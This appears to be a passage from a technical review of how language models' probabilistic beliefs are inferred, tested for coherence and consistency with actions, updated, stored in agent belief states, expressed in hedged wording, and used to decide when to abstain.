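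Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a given player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two versions of a social science survey experiment would produce the higher average response.

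Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked about the probability directly: one for a number, one for a choice among five probability ranges, and one for a Likert rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no guidance on how to decide, and the other 12 presented four decision problems in three equivalent ways. For example, a prompt could tell the model to screen if the probability was at least 33.3%, offer a two-for-one bet, or specify that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one.

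The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations separately for each model and domain, then tested them on held-out cases. They inferred z from the three probability reports to predict the 13 decisions, and from the decisions to predict the reports. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which extends AUROC to replies with more than two possible values. For highly capable models, the predictions scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in replies. Scores were much lower for weaker models. Adding a second hidden variable or allowing more flexible curves brought no detectable improvement.

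Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the fitted equations capture more than the quirks of each question by predicting decisions in a framing or domain they had left out of the fitting. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, but became much worse for weaker ones.

Easy comparisons raise the scores somewhat. An elderly patient with diabetes and high blood pressure is clearly at more risk than a healthy young one, so even a fairly inconsistent model can rank them the same way on every question. Another experiment avoids this problem by measuring variation within a single case. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote several pieces of reasoning about each case, and the researchers sampled several stated probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in those probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model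 was continuing. Replies also generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. A belief inferred in one conversation may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model will do in another.

### How much a single report captures

For strong models, the expense of asking 16 questions about every claim seems unnecessary. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based only on the stated probability with predictions based on all the replies except the one they were predicting. For the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the concordance above chance. It recovered less for weak models.

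They report no separate score for the Likert reply. They pool it with the number and the choice of range when they predict decisions, and average the scores for all three when they predict reports. Their results therefore can't show whether a Likert reply would work as well as a number. One disadvantage of the Likert reply is that it has only five options, so different cases can get the same reply. Someone could measure the resulting loss by using the same equations to infer z from the Likert reply alone.

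A model also may not act on its belief as instructed, even when the summary of that belief is good. The weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent probability threshold, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder note that the difference could reflect risk aversion instead of a mistake. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. It therefore specifies the losses for each decision and uses tasks with a known correct probability to check the belief and the decision separately.

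### Predicting behaviour and matching the world

The equations for z do not include outcomes. Suppose a model gives every patient over 60 a probability of about 0.9 of having kidney disease, recommends screening all of them, and accepts every bet that they have it. Its z for these patients will be close to 0.9 and will predict the model's behaviour very well. If only 30% of them have the disease, z will still be about 0.6 too high.

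Combining replies to more questions reduces noise but keeps any bias the replies share. If a model's stated probabilities are too high, z will be too high, because the Beta equation sets the scale of z. The part of a rating that Kumaran links to committing to an answer could also enter z, since it affects both ratings and decisions.

Whether z counts as a belief depends on what we require of a belief. Smolin and Wilder discuss the interpretationist view, without claiming to settle the philosophical question. On this view, a system has a belief if attributing it, together with suitable desires, predicts the system's actions well enough. Hofweber and colleagues hold that truth is the standard of correctness for a belief, so a chef's false belief in her own talent would be defective even if it helped her in the kitchen. A high concordance meets the interpretationist condition but doesn't show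 that the belief is true.

The value z is another probability-like score. If a system needs a probability, a developer can recalibrate z against known outcomes, using the same lookup table or logistic curve as for a rating.

### Checking a stated belief against actions

Outcomes can also show whether a stated probability omits information that affects a model's decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of having a disease, and 30 of them have it, so the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In separate requests, the model diagnoses the disease in 50 of these patients and rules it out in the other 50. If 20 of the first group have the disease but only 10 of the second do, the diagnoses reflect some information about who is ill that the stated probabilities omit.

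Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn this into a general test:

action ⊥ outcome | stated belief

Among cases with the same stated belief, the action should give no further information about the outcome. This provably holds for any agent that acts on its stated belief and roughly pursues its goals, whatever they are, as long as its preferences depend only on the action and the outcome.

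The test covered GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models diagnosed heart disease and diabetes from real patient data, and assessed feverish and crying children in simulated cases from an expert's probability model. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, a statistical test found that the actions carried information about the outcome beyond the stated probabilities, even after those probabilities were recalibrated.

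The action often added little information to the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues measured this information by how much the squared error of a prediction fell when the predictor saw the action as well as the stated probability. In the example of 100 patients, the error falls from 0.21 to 0.20, or by about 5%. The average reduction was 15% for Llama and between 5% and 6% for the other three models, and it was clearly above zero in 8 of the 16 combinations. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, the statistical test detected extra information, but the predictions did not improve.

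Rounding could cause a model to fail this test. If its estimates for the 100 patients ran from 0.2 to 0.4 and it stated 0.3 for all of them, its decisions would reflect differences in its estimates that the stated number omits. Combining several replies should reduce this problem. When Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check with z in place of the stated number, the decisions of highly capable models contained little information beyond z. But they had inferred z from all 16 replies, including the decision they were checking, which makes the check easier to pass.

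Other causes are harder to fix by asking more questions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) concludes that models have only a limited ability to report which attributes drive their decisions.

A model that chose its actions and stated probabilities at random would pass the test, because its actions would contain no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that the model choose actions suited to the disease more often as its stated probability rises. The evidence clearly supported this in 9 of the 16 combinations and contradicted it in one, Llama on fever. Even a model that meets both requirements might be misreporting its belief in a sophisticated way, so the tests can show that a stated probability is not the model's belief but cannot confirm that it is.

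### Coherence tests

Coherence tests need neither actions nor outcomes, only a model's probabilities for related claims.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran an early set of these tests on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They asked separately for the probabilities of pairs of events, such as cold and rainy weather, and of their combinations. They then calculated quantities that probability theory requires to be zero, such as

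P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

None of the models was perfectly coherent, although larger ones came closer. As in people, the errors were near zero when a formula had as many plus signs as minus signs, and grew with each extra plus sign.

One explanation is that the stated numbers are pulled towards 0.5. Suppose a model states 0.8 times its underlying probability plus 0.1. Its numbers for a claim and its negation will still sum to 1, so the simplest coherence test won't detect the pull. But if two events can't both happen and have underlying probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the model will state 0.34 and 0.26, which sum to 0.60, but only 0.50 for "one or the other".

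The midpoint rule for a five-point scale can introduce incoherence, because each midpoint is 0.8 times the linear score plus 0.1. Suppose a model rates "the bridge opened in 1931" at 2, "the bridge opened in 1932" at 2, and "it opened in one of those years" at 3. Linear rescaling gives coherent probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Midpoints give 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, so the two single-year probabilities add up to 0.6 instead of 0.5. Some incoherence in stored beliefs may therefore come from the mapping.

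In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 more recent models on a larger network of claims. They showed each model a stock's recent returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. They measured incoherence by finding the nearest coherent set of probabilities and recording the largest change to any single probability needed to reach it. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. Raising the first two numbers and lowering the third by about 0.011 each removes the conflict.

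The average change needed to make a model's probabilities coherent ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although coherent probabilities can still be wrong.

Coherence also depends on how the prompt presents the questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, asking about all 14 events in one request removed almost all the incoherence. Adding irrelevant remarks increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. One of the most harmful remarks was a user's note that their gut feeling was around 70%.

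*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports a similar effect with questions about future events. Three models answered each question in its own chat, and for almost every pairing of model and probability rule, the model broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions shared a chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. The lower rate may not reflect a stable belief, because a model that has just written 0.7 for a claim can get 0.3 for its negation by subtraction. The results from separate chats are therefore more relevant to a system that collects ratings in separate requests.

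A model's probabilities can also be consistent with its actions without being coherent. Yamin and colleagues tested whether the probability a model gave for a patient matched the average of the probabilities it gave after learning one more fact, weighted by how likely each possible answer was. If a patient has a 0.25 probability of being a smoker, and the disease has a probability of 0.6 for smokers and 0.2 for others, the probability before asking about smoking should be 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.30. Models that did well on the tests comparing probabilities with actions did not necessarily do well on this coherence test.

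### Updating on evidence

A belief state also has to change correctly when evidence arrives. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that among models trained only to predict text, larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues tested five newer models on an invented task, classifying proteins from experimental results. The prompt gave all the probabilities needed to calculate the correct answer. None of the models updated accurately without written reasoning, but the three that supported it came very close to the correct probabilities when they used it. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as an ideal reasoner, but only when it wrote and ran code.

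When a task doesn't supply probabilities, the model has to provide its own, and correct arithmetic may no longer be enough. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' updates departed from Bayes' rule, using the models' own starting probabilities and estimates of how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis. Some ways of giving a model evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates and others did not, but the non-Bayesian updates often led to better task results. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities described the world badly.

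The earlier Sydney Harbour Bridge example shows how this can happen. The year 1934 started at 0.20, and a web page giving that year lowered the probability of 1932 from 0.75 to 0.31, assuming such a page was eight times as likely if 1934 was the true year. If websites often copy wrong dates from each other, so that the page is only twice as likely, the correct figure is 0.63. A model that broke Bayes' rule by underreacting to the page would end up closer to 0.63 than one that followed the rule with the mistaken factor of eight.

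## Conditioning generation on the belief state

A stored belief affects later text only if software passes it to the component that produces that text. The simplest way is to put it in the prompt. After storing 0.75 for the claim that a bridge opened in 1932, a system could begin its next request with "You are fairly confident that the bridge opened in 1932." Other systems use the number to set the tone of an answer, edit a finished answer or choose between drafts. Some give an agent its stored beliefs instead of its full observation history. The number needs to be a calibrated probability if the wording tells readers how likely an answer is to be right, but a system can choose the best draft as long as the numbers rank the drafts correctly.

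### Matching the wording to the score

*Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to control how confident Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot sounds, using control tokens, which are extra input symbols that the chatbot has learned to associate with a style. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the chatbot's answer was correct. If this probability was above 0.375, the system added the token for confident wording. Otherwise it added the token for hedged wording, which produced openings such as "I'm not sure, but I think".

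BlenderBot answered only about 5% of the trivia questions correctly. Without the tokens, it gave 1,062 of its 3,793 answers confidently, and 13.7% of those were right. With them, it gave 72 confidently, and 38.9% were right. This is a large improvement, but most of the confident answers were still wrong. The system also hedged most of its correct answers, giving only 28 of roughly 190 confidently. Because it effectively had only two tones, an answer with an estimated probability of 0.40 sounded the same as one with 0.78.

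Changing a chatbot's tone can also change the content of its answers. When Mielke and colleagues gave an early version only the question and the confident token, 57% of the original chatbot's correct answers stayed correct. They then trained the chatbot to rephrase an existing answer, which raised the figure to 88%.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* also edits a finished answer, but with a much finer choice of wording. It starts from a Beta distribution for the answer's confidence and corrects the mean by logistic scaling. It then looks up the five closest phrases in a list of hedges, each with its own Beta distribution, and gives them to a language model that rewrites the answer. When the starting distribution came from repeated sampling, the method cut calibration error in the final wording by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions. Giving the rewriting model the distribution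 itself instead of the phrases worked less well.

These tests used three language models in place of human readers. The same three models had scored the phrases in the list, so the rewritten answers suit those models in particular, although the researchers also compared them with human judgments. Rewriting also can't make up for a score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

The paper's other measure, "faithfulness divergence", needs more caution. It treats the outcome as one new observation, which adds 1 to α if the answer is correct and 1 to β if it is wrong, and measures how far this moves the distribution:

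divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Unlike the Brier score, it does not reward conveying the true probability that an answer is correct. Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being correct and α + β is 10. The expected divergence is 0.42 if readers take the wording to mean 0.9, but 0.28 if they take it to mean 0.75. A method can therefore improve its score by hedging too much, so the fall in calibration error is better evidence that the rewriting works.

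Another option is to keep the confident tone and make the claim less specific. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme) samples 100 answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. Suppose 60 answers date the bridge to 1932, 25 to 1934 and 15 to other years. If the final answer must cover at least 80 of the samples, it has to include both 1932 and 1934, and a language model might write "in the early 1930s".

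The 80 is another uncalibrated score. Jiang and colleagues use questions with known answers to find which thresholds keep the error rate below a chosen limit, and their statistical test gives a guarantee that holds on average for similar questions. With this method, a small Llama model made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a hard set of questions. The comparison favours Llama, which could give vague answers that are easier to get right, while GPT-4o had to be specific. For example, the system wrongly said that the performer Pepi Litman was born in Kyiv, but its vaguer answer, "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", was correct. If the reader only needs the country, the vaguer answer is more useful than no answer.

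### Choosing between drafts

*Self-RAG* (2023) trained a model to rate its own output with special tokens as it writes. Some tokens record whether a retrieved passage is relevant and whether it supports the text. Another rates the usefulness of the whole response from 1 to 5 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The model writes in segments, and the ratings guide a beam search (*Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, 2026), which keeps the best few versions at each step and continues from those.

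To rank versions by usefulness, software can give each rating a weight and average the weights using the token probabilities:

usefulness = Σ w_k·p_k

Suppose the weights rise in equal steps from −1 for a rating of 1 to 1 for a rating of 5. Draft A always gets a 4, so it scores 0.5. Draft B gets a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 2 with probability 0.4, so it scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and A ranks higher. If the weight for a 4 were 0.2 instead of 0.5, A would score 0.2 and B would rank higher, even though the weights would still increase with the rating.

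The weights don't have to be probabilities. If the software ranks drafts only by usefulness, multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change which draft ranks first. But if it adds usefulness to another score, such as the draft's token probability, the size of the weights determines how much usefulness counts relative to that score. A developer can choose the weights by testing which values lead to the best responses.

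### A belief state in place of the history

As an agent explores a building or a website, its record of past steps grows until it no longer fits in the prompt. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) replaces this record with a list of claims, each with one of seven certainty labels. At each step, a belief model uses the goal, the previous list and the latest observation to write a new list. A policy model then chooses an action based on the goal, the new list and the latest observation, without access to the earlier history.

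| Label | Instruction for using it | Nominal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Observed this turn | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | Observed earlier, with no contradicting evidence since | – |
| Probable | Inferred from the goal or a strong pattern | 0.75 |
| Possible | Not visited yet, but there is some reason to believe it | 0.50 |
| Unlikely | Nearby rooms visited, but no support found | – |
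| Doubtful | Contradicting evidence exists | 0.25 |
| Unknown | No evidence | 0.00 |

In one game, the agent stands in a pantry with a closed door to the south. The belief model lists the south exit as "possible" and the location of a cookbook as "unknown". After the agent opens the door, the exit becomes "confirmed" and the cookbook's location stays "unknown".

Singh and colleagues first trained the belief model to imitate lists written by GPT-5.4 mini, mainly to teach it the format. They then trained both models together by reinforcement learning. The policy model earned 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing. The belief model earned

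reward = format × ¼ × (tracking + correctness + diversity + success)

Format is close to a pass mark, because a badly structured list earns nothing. Success pays more for finishing sooner. Another language model judges the next two terms:

tracking = new facts recorded / all new facts × (1 − outdated claims / all claims)

correctness = (correct claims + ½ × partly correct claims) / claims that can be checked

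Diversity is the entropy of the labels in the list, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

These rewards don't encourage calibrated labels. A true claim with a badly chosen label counts as partly correct, but a false claim scores nothing, even if the agent labels it "doubtful" rather than "confirmed". The diversity reward can even favour wrong labels. If the agent has just observed seven facts and labels them all "confirmed", it gets 1 for correctness and 0 for diversity. If it instead uses each label once, it gets 1 for diversity and, even if the judge accepts only one of the labels, 4/7 for correctness. The total rises from 1 to 1.57, although the labels are worse.

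The models still performed well. Singh and colleagues trained them only on quest games, then tested them on 200 games in each of three text-adventure settings: following a quest, finding treasure in a maze and cooking from a recipe. The table shows the average percentage of games won, first for complete methods and then for altered versions of Agent-BRACE.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
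| Untrained model | 4.7 | 65.3 |
| Trained to act on the full history | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| PABU, which keeps selected past steps and tracks progress | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Belief model rewarded only for success | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| Belief model not trained further | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Plain summary without labels | 39.4 | 45.3 |

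Agent-BRACE also kept the prompt at a nearly constant length. The larger model won 69.0% of cooking games, compared with 75.5% for the model trained on the full history. But in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it succeeded 30.7% of the time, compared with 27.9%.

Reducing seven labels to two lowered the larger model's average score by 14.0 points and the smaller model's by 4.5. Each average covers 600 games, and chance differences between games give a standard error of roughly 2.6 points, so the larger model's drop is clear and the smaller model's is borderline. Most of the smaller model's drop came from the treasure games.

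This is good evidence that the extra labels help, but weaker evidence that they help by expressing degrees of probability, because they also record where a claim came from. "Almost certain" means that the agent saw something earlier, and "possible" often marks a place it has not visited. An agent looking for treasure could use that information without treating the labels as numbers. Comparing the seven labels with seven tags that describe only the source of each claim would help distinguish the two explanations.

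### Are the labels calibrated?

Singh and colleagues conclude that the labels become better calibrated during a game. They replaced each label with its nominal probability and had a language model check the claims against the true state of the game. The Brier score fell from 0.40 at the start to 0.28 by step 14. They describe this as well below the 0.25 expected from chance, but it is above 0.25 and therefore worse than the score from storing 0.5 for every claim.

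Scoring "unknown" at 0 causes much of the error. Claims with this label were true 68% of the time in the early steps and 54% in the later ones, so their average squared error was 0.68 early on and 0.54 later. Scoring them at 0.5 would have made the error 0.25 both times. If 30% of the early claims were "unknown" (an invented share), this change alone would lower the overall Brier score from 0.40 to 0.27.

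A value of 0 also contradicts the instruction to use "unknown" when there is no evidence, because it treats ignorance as disbelief. Some of these entries aren't claims that could be true or false. "Whether the shelf contains any items is unknown" reports missing information, so it would make more sense to leave it out of the score.

The Brier score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 because the agent had seen more of its surroundings and could confirm more claims, so the fall doesn't show that the labels improved, either. "Confirmed" claims were true at least 95% of the time, so their average error was at most 0.05, and their share of the list grew from 21% to 52%. The other claims must therefore have had an average error of about 0.5 at the start and no less at the end.

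The policy model does so well with badly calibrated labels because it never uses their nominal probabilities. It takes the words as input and learns which actions tend to succeed when each word appears. If "unknown" exits are usually worth trying, the policy can learn to try them, even though the nominal probability of "unknown" is 0. Swapping the words "doubtful" and "probable" throughout training might slow learning, because the models have already learned the words' usual meanings, but it would not remove any information from the list.

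This works only while the two models are used together. A person reading the list, or a program that acts whenever a claim is above 0.8, needs calibrated values. A lookup table fitted to checked claims could supply them. The table would have to account for the stage of the game, because the accuracy of "unknown" changed by 14 points between early and late steps.

### Ratings fed back to simulated agents

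Simulations of public opinion often include an agent's rating in its prompt. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, each agent begins with a number from 0 to 1 based on its position in a social network. Software converts the number to a sentence such as "You somewhat agree with the statement". The same sentence also appears at the top of the prompt used to measure the agent's belief as a number after each round.

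These conversions don't always match. In simulations with two opposing persuaders, the software uses seven equal bands, one for each option in the belief question, so an agent that repeats its prompt keeps the same phrase. With one persuader, it uses only four bands, all neutral or favourable, and gives the neutral sentence to any agent below 0.3. If an agent at 0.2 repeats "neutral", its measured belief becomes 0.5. The four bands convert 0.5 to "somewhat agree", which is scored as 0.83 when the agent repeats it, and 0.83 becomes "strongly agree", which is scored as 1. The agent would go from 0.2 to 1 in three rounds without reading any posts.

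Whether this happened depends on which belief the sentence is based on, and the paper is inconsistent about that. It is the agent's current belief according to the main text, but the starting belief according to the table of agent roles. If it is the starting belief, the sentence never changes, and the mismatch can cause only one jump, from 0.2 to 0.5.

The results are consistent with such an effect. With one persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the sparser networks moved towards the persuader's view, depending on the model. Yet the number of the persuader's posts an agent saw had almost no relation to its next change in belief, though this could also be because most agents saw similar numbers of posts. With two persuaders, where the conversions match, each post moved the reader's belief by about 0.003 to 0.007 towards its author's side, adding up to between a sixth and a third of the scale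 over ten rounds.

Agents can also see each other's ratings. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave 12 models the personal details of 341 people who had taken part in an earlier experiment. Each model rated a political statement on a five-point scale, saw the ratings that the real participant had seen, and could then change its own. The researchers correlated two quantities:

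- the average rating of the others minus the model's first rating
- the model's second rating minus its first

The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, averaging 0.47 for those without written reasoning. Proma and colleagues conclude that models conform more than people do. But the change in rating and the gap between the others' average and the first rating are both calculated by subtracting the first rating, so they rise together when that rating is low. If the others' average hardly varied, a model that ignored it and picked a new rating at random would have a correlation of about 0.7. The models did change their ratings more than people did, but the researchers used a high temperature, which makes replies more random, so some of that change may have been inconsistency rather than conformity.

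### Drift and errors that persist

A stored rating can become outdated even if nobody tries to change the model's views. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views before and after having them debate, read or do research. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had switched sides on 54.7% of the questions and Claude 4 Sonnet on 24.9%. On a 0–100 agreement scale, GPT-5's ratings moved an average of 29 points away from its original side.

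Changes were smaller when no one was arguing with the model. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 switched sides on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. After doing its own research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated views but 9.9% of its choices in tasks that implied a political view, so a system that monitored only the ratings would have missed most of that change.

These shifts aren't necessarily mistakes, since a good argument should change a belief and most of the questions had no checkable answer. But a rating from the start of a session may no longer describe the model that uses it an hour later. Asking again gives an up-to-date rating only if the old one doesn't influence the reply.

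Suppose a system has stored a probability of 0.75 for 1932, includes it in the prompt, and requests a new rating. The prompt adds no new evidence, so the rating should still be 0.75. If the model treats the stored rating as fresh evidence of the same strength, it multiplies the odds of 3 to 1 by 3, which raises the probability to 0.90. Another round raises it to 0.96. The system can avoid this by giving the model the evidence behind the old rating instead of the rating itself.

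An agent that keeps only a belief state may lose the evidence behind it. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) compared models that acted on a written belief state alone with models that also had the full history. The models without the history did worse in many settings. They left out facts, reasoned badly about new ones or recorded events that had never happened, and these errors carried over into later belief states. In a code-breaking game, for example, a model could wrongly assume that no character appeared twice and rule out the right answer. Models often corrected such errors after contradictory feedback, but by then they might have wasted too many turns to win.

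Certainty labels can make such an error harder to remove. Under Agent-BRACE's instructions, an earlier observation stays "almost certain" until something contradicts it. If the belief model wrongly records that a room is empty, the policy is unlikely to go back, so it may never receive the observation that would correct the error.

Training a model to produce better belief states reduces these losses. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded a model for belief states that could be used to reconstruct past information, its shortfall against a model with the full history fell from 21% to 8% on a programming task. A developer can also store the original observations outside the prompt. The agent still works from a short list, but software can check a claim against those observations before the agent takes an irreversible step.

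## Abstaining when confidence is low

A system can also use a stored probability to decide whether to answer. For the bridge question, the system can answer 1932, which the model rated 4 out of 5, or say that it doesn't know. The better choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Deriving the threshold from payoffs

If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it is worth on average

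p × R_correct + (1 − p) × R_wrong

where R_correct and R_wrong are the values of a correct and a wrong answer. Answering is better than abstaining when this average exceeds R_abstain, the value of abstaining. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (R_abstain − R_wrong) / (R_correct − R_wrong)

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, credits the rule of abstaining below a confidence threshold to C. K. Chow, who published it in a 1970 paper on recognition systems that can reject an input. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2.33 and abstaining scores 0, the threshold is 2.33/3.33, or 0.7. Adding a constant to all three payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged. A scoring scheme that awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.7 for abstaining therefore leads to the same choices.

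In the running example of 1,000 answers, linear rescaling stores 0.75 for a rating of 4 and 1 for a rating of 5, so the system gives the answers in both groups. It gets 600 right and 200 wrong, which scores 600 − 467, or 133 points. A system that stores the observed accuracies, 0.65 for a 4 and 0.85 for a 5, gives only the answers rated 5 and scores 340 − 140, or 200 points. Giving the answers rated 4 loses 67 points, even though most of them are correct. The midpoint rule stores 0.70 for a 4, which is exactly the threshold, so its score depends on whether the system answers when the stored value is "greater than" or "at least" the threshold.

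### Choosing a cut-off on a short scale

A cut-off policy answers when the rating is at or above some point and abstains below it. A scale with K points allows only K + 1 such policies, counting the one that never answers. With five ratings there are six:

| Ratings answered | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 100% | 68.8% | −40 |
| 2 to 5 | 98% | 69.8% | −7 |
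| 3 to 5 | 94% | 71.3% | 40 |
| 4 and 5 | 80% | 75.0% | 133 |
| 5 only | 40% | 85.0% | 200 |
| None | 0% | – | 0 |

Any increasing mapping combined with any threshold selects one of these rows, so abstention requires much less of a mapping than calibration does. At a threshold of 0.7, the mapping only has to put a 4 below 0.7 and a 5 above it. Storing 0 for ratings 1 to 4 and 1 for a 5 gives an ECE of 0.408, much worse than the 0.108 from linear rescaling, but it scores 200 points instead of 133.

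The developer doesn't need to know the exact penalty for an error, because answering only the 5s is best for any threshold between 0.65 and 0.85, which covers penalties from about 1.9 to 5.7 points. The developer does need enough labelled answers near the cut. The 400 answers rated 4 give a 95% range of 0.60 to 0.695 for their true accuracy, the top of which is only just below the threshold. Calibrating the whole scale becomes useful when the stakes vary between questions, because each change in the threshold may then require a different cut.

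The drawback of a short scale is that no policy gives coverage between 40% and 80%. A longer scale adds policies only if the model uses the extra points. In Dai and Wang's tests, one model used only 15 of the 101 numbers from 0 to 100, which allows 16 policies instead of 102. Token probabilities can also separate answers that share a rating.

### Stating the scoring rule

Software can apply the threshold outside the model by comparing the stored number with 0.7. The prompt can instead state the threshold or the payoffs and let the model decide whether to answer. An outside threshold needs a mapping from ratings to probabilities and usually labelled answers, but raising it can never make the system answer more questions. A threshold stated in the prompt needs neither, but it works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right and compares that estimate with the threshold.

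*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling models the scoring rule used to grade them. Most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero and a model does best by always guessing. An older remedy is to penalise errors without telling the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, deducts 4 points for each wrong answer. This implies a threshold of 0.8, but the systems see only the questions. The test therefore measures how cautious a product is by default, and it penalises a product designed for lower stakes.

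Kalai and colleagues instead put the rule in the prompt. They reward abstention with t points, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so t is also the threshold. A penalty of L points for errors is equivalent to a reward of

t = L / (1 + L)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the work, argues that a single model could be the best at every confidence threshold if the prompt states the threshold. Otherwise, a model has to trade accuracy against errors without knowing how much weight each carries.

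Penalizing errors can change rankings a lot. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. GPT-4o came second on accuracy, with 38% correct. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it fell to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which got only 5% right but declined to answer 75% of the questions. A system that never answered would have beaten all eight, because none was right on more than 47% of its attempts. Ravikumar accepts that such a system would be useless despite ranking first, and recommends publishing scores for a range of thresholds.

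Kalai and colleagues tested stated rules on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that all four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At 0.75 and 0.9, however, each scored less than it would have by always abstaining, so its answers were right less often than the threshold required.

### Implicit and instructed thresholds

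*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran and four colleagues, examines how models decide to abstain. The researchers converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and ran a four-phase experiment.

In phase 1, the models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling, and separately asked for a confidence rating on a scale of ten labelled classes. Phase 2 added abstention as a fifth option and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. If its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, about 60% of those it withheld would have been correct, so it gave up many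 correct answers for a modest gain in accuracy.

Nobody had given the models a threshold, but the researchers could infer one by fitting

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

where confidence is the corrected token probability from phase 1. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time on a question of average difficulty.

In phase 4, the prompt gave an explicit threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The model was to estimate its chance of being right without writing the number down, and to abstain if the estimate was below the threshold. The last column of the table shows the instructed threshold at which a model with 80% confidence abstains half the time. This should be 80% for a model that follows the instruction.

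| Model | Abstention in phase 2 | Implicit threshold | Instructed threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 67.5% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |

The implicit thresholds are rough estimates. GPT-4o's is 77% in the regression that the researchers report, but about 56% in a simpler regression that uses only confidence. Abstention also declines gradually around the thresholds, and GPT-4o still abstains about 38% of the time when its confidence is 10 points above its implicit threshold.

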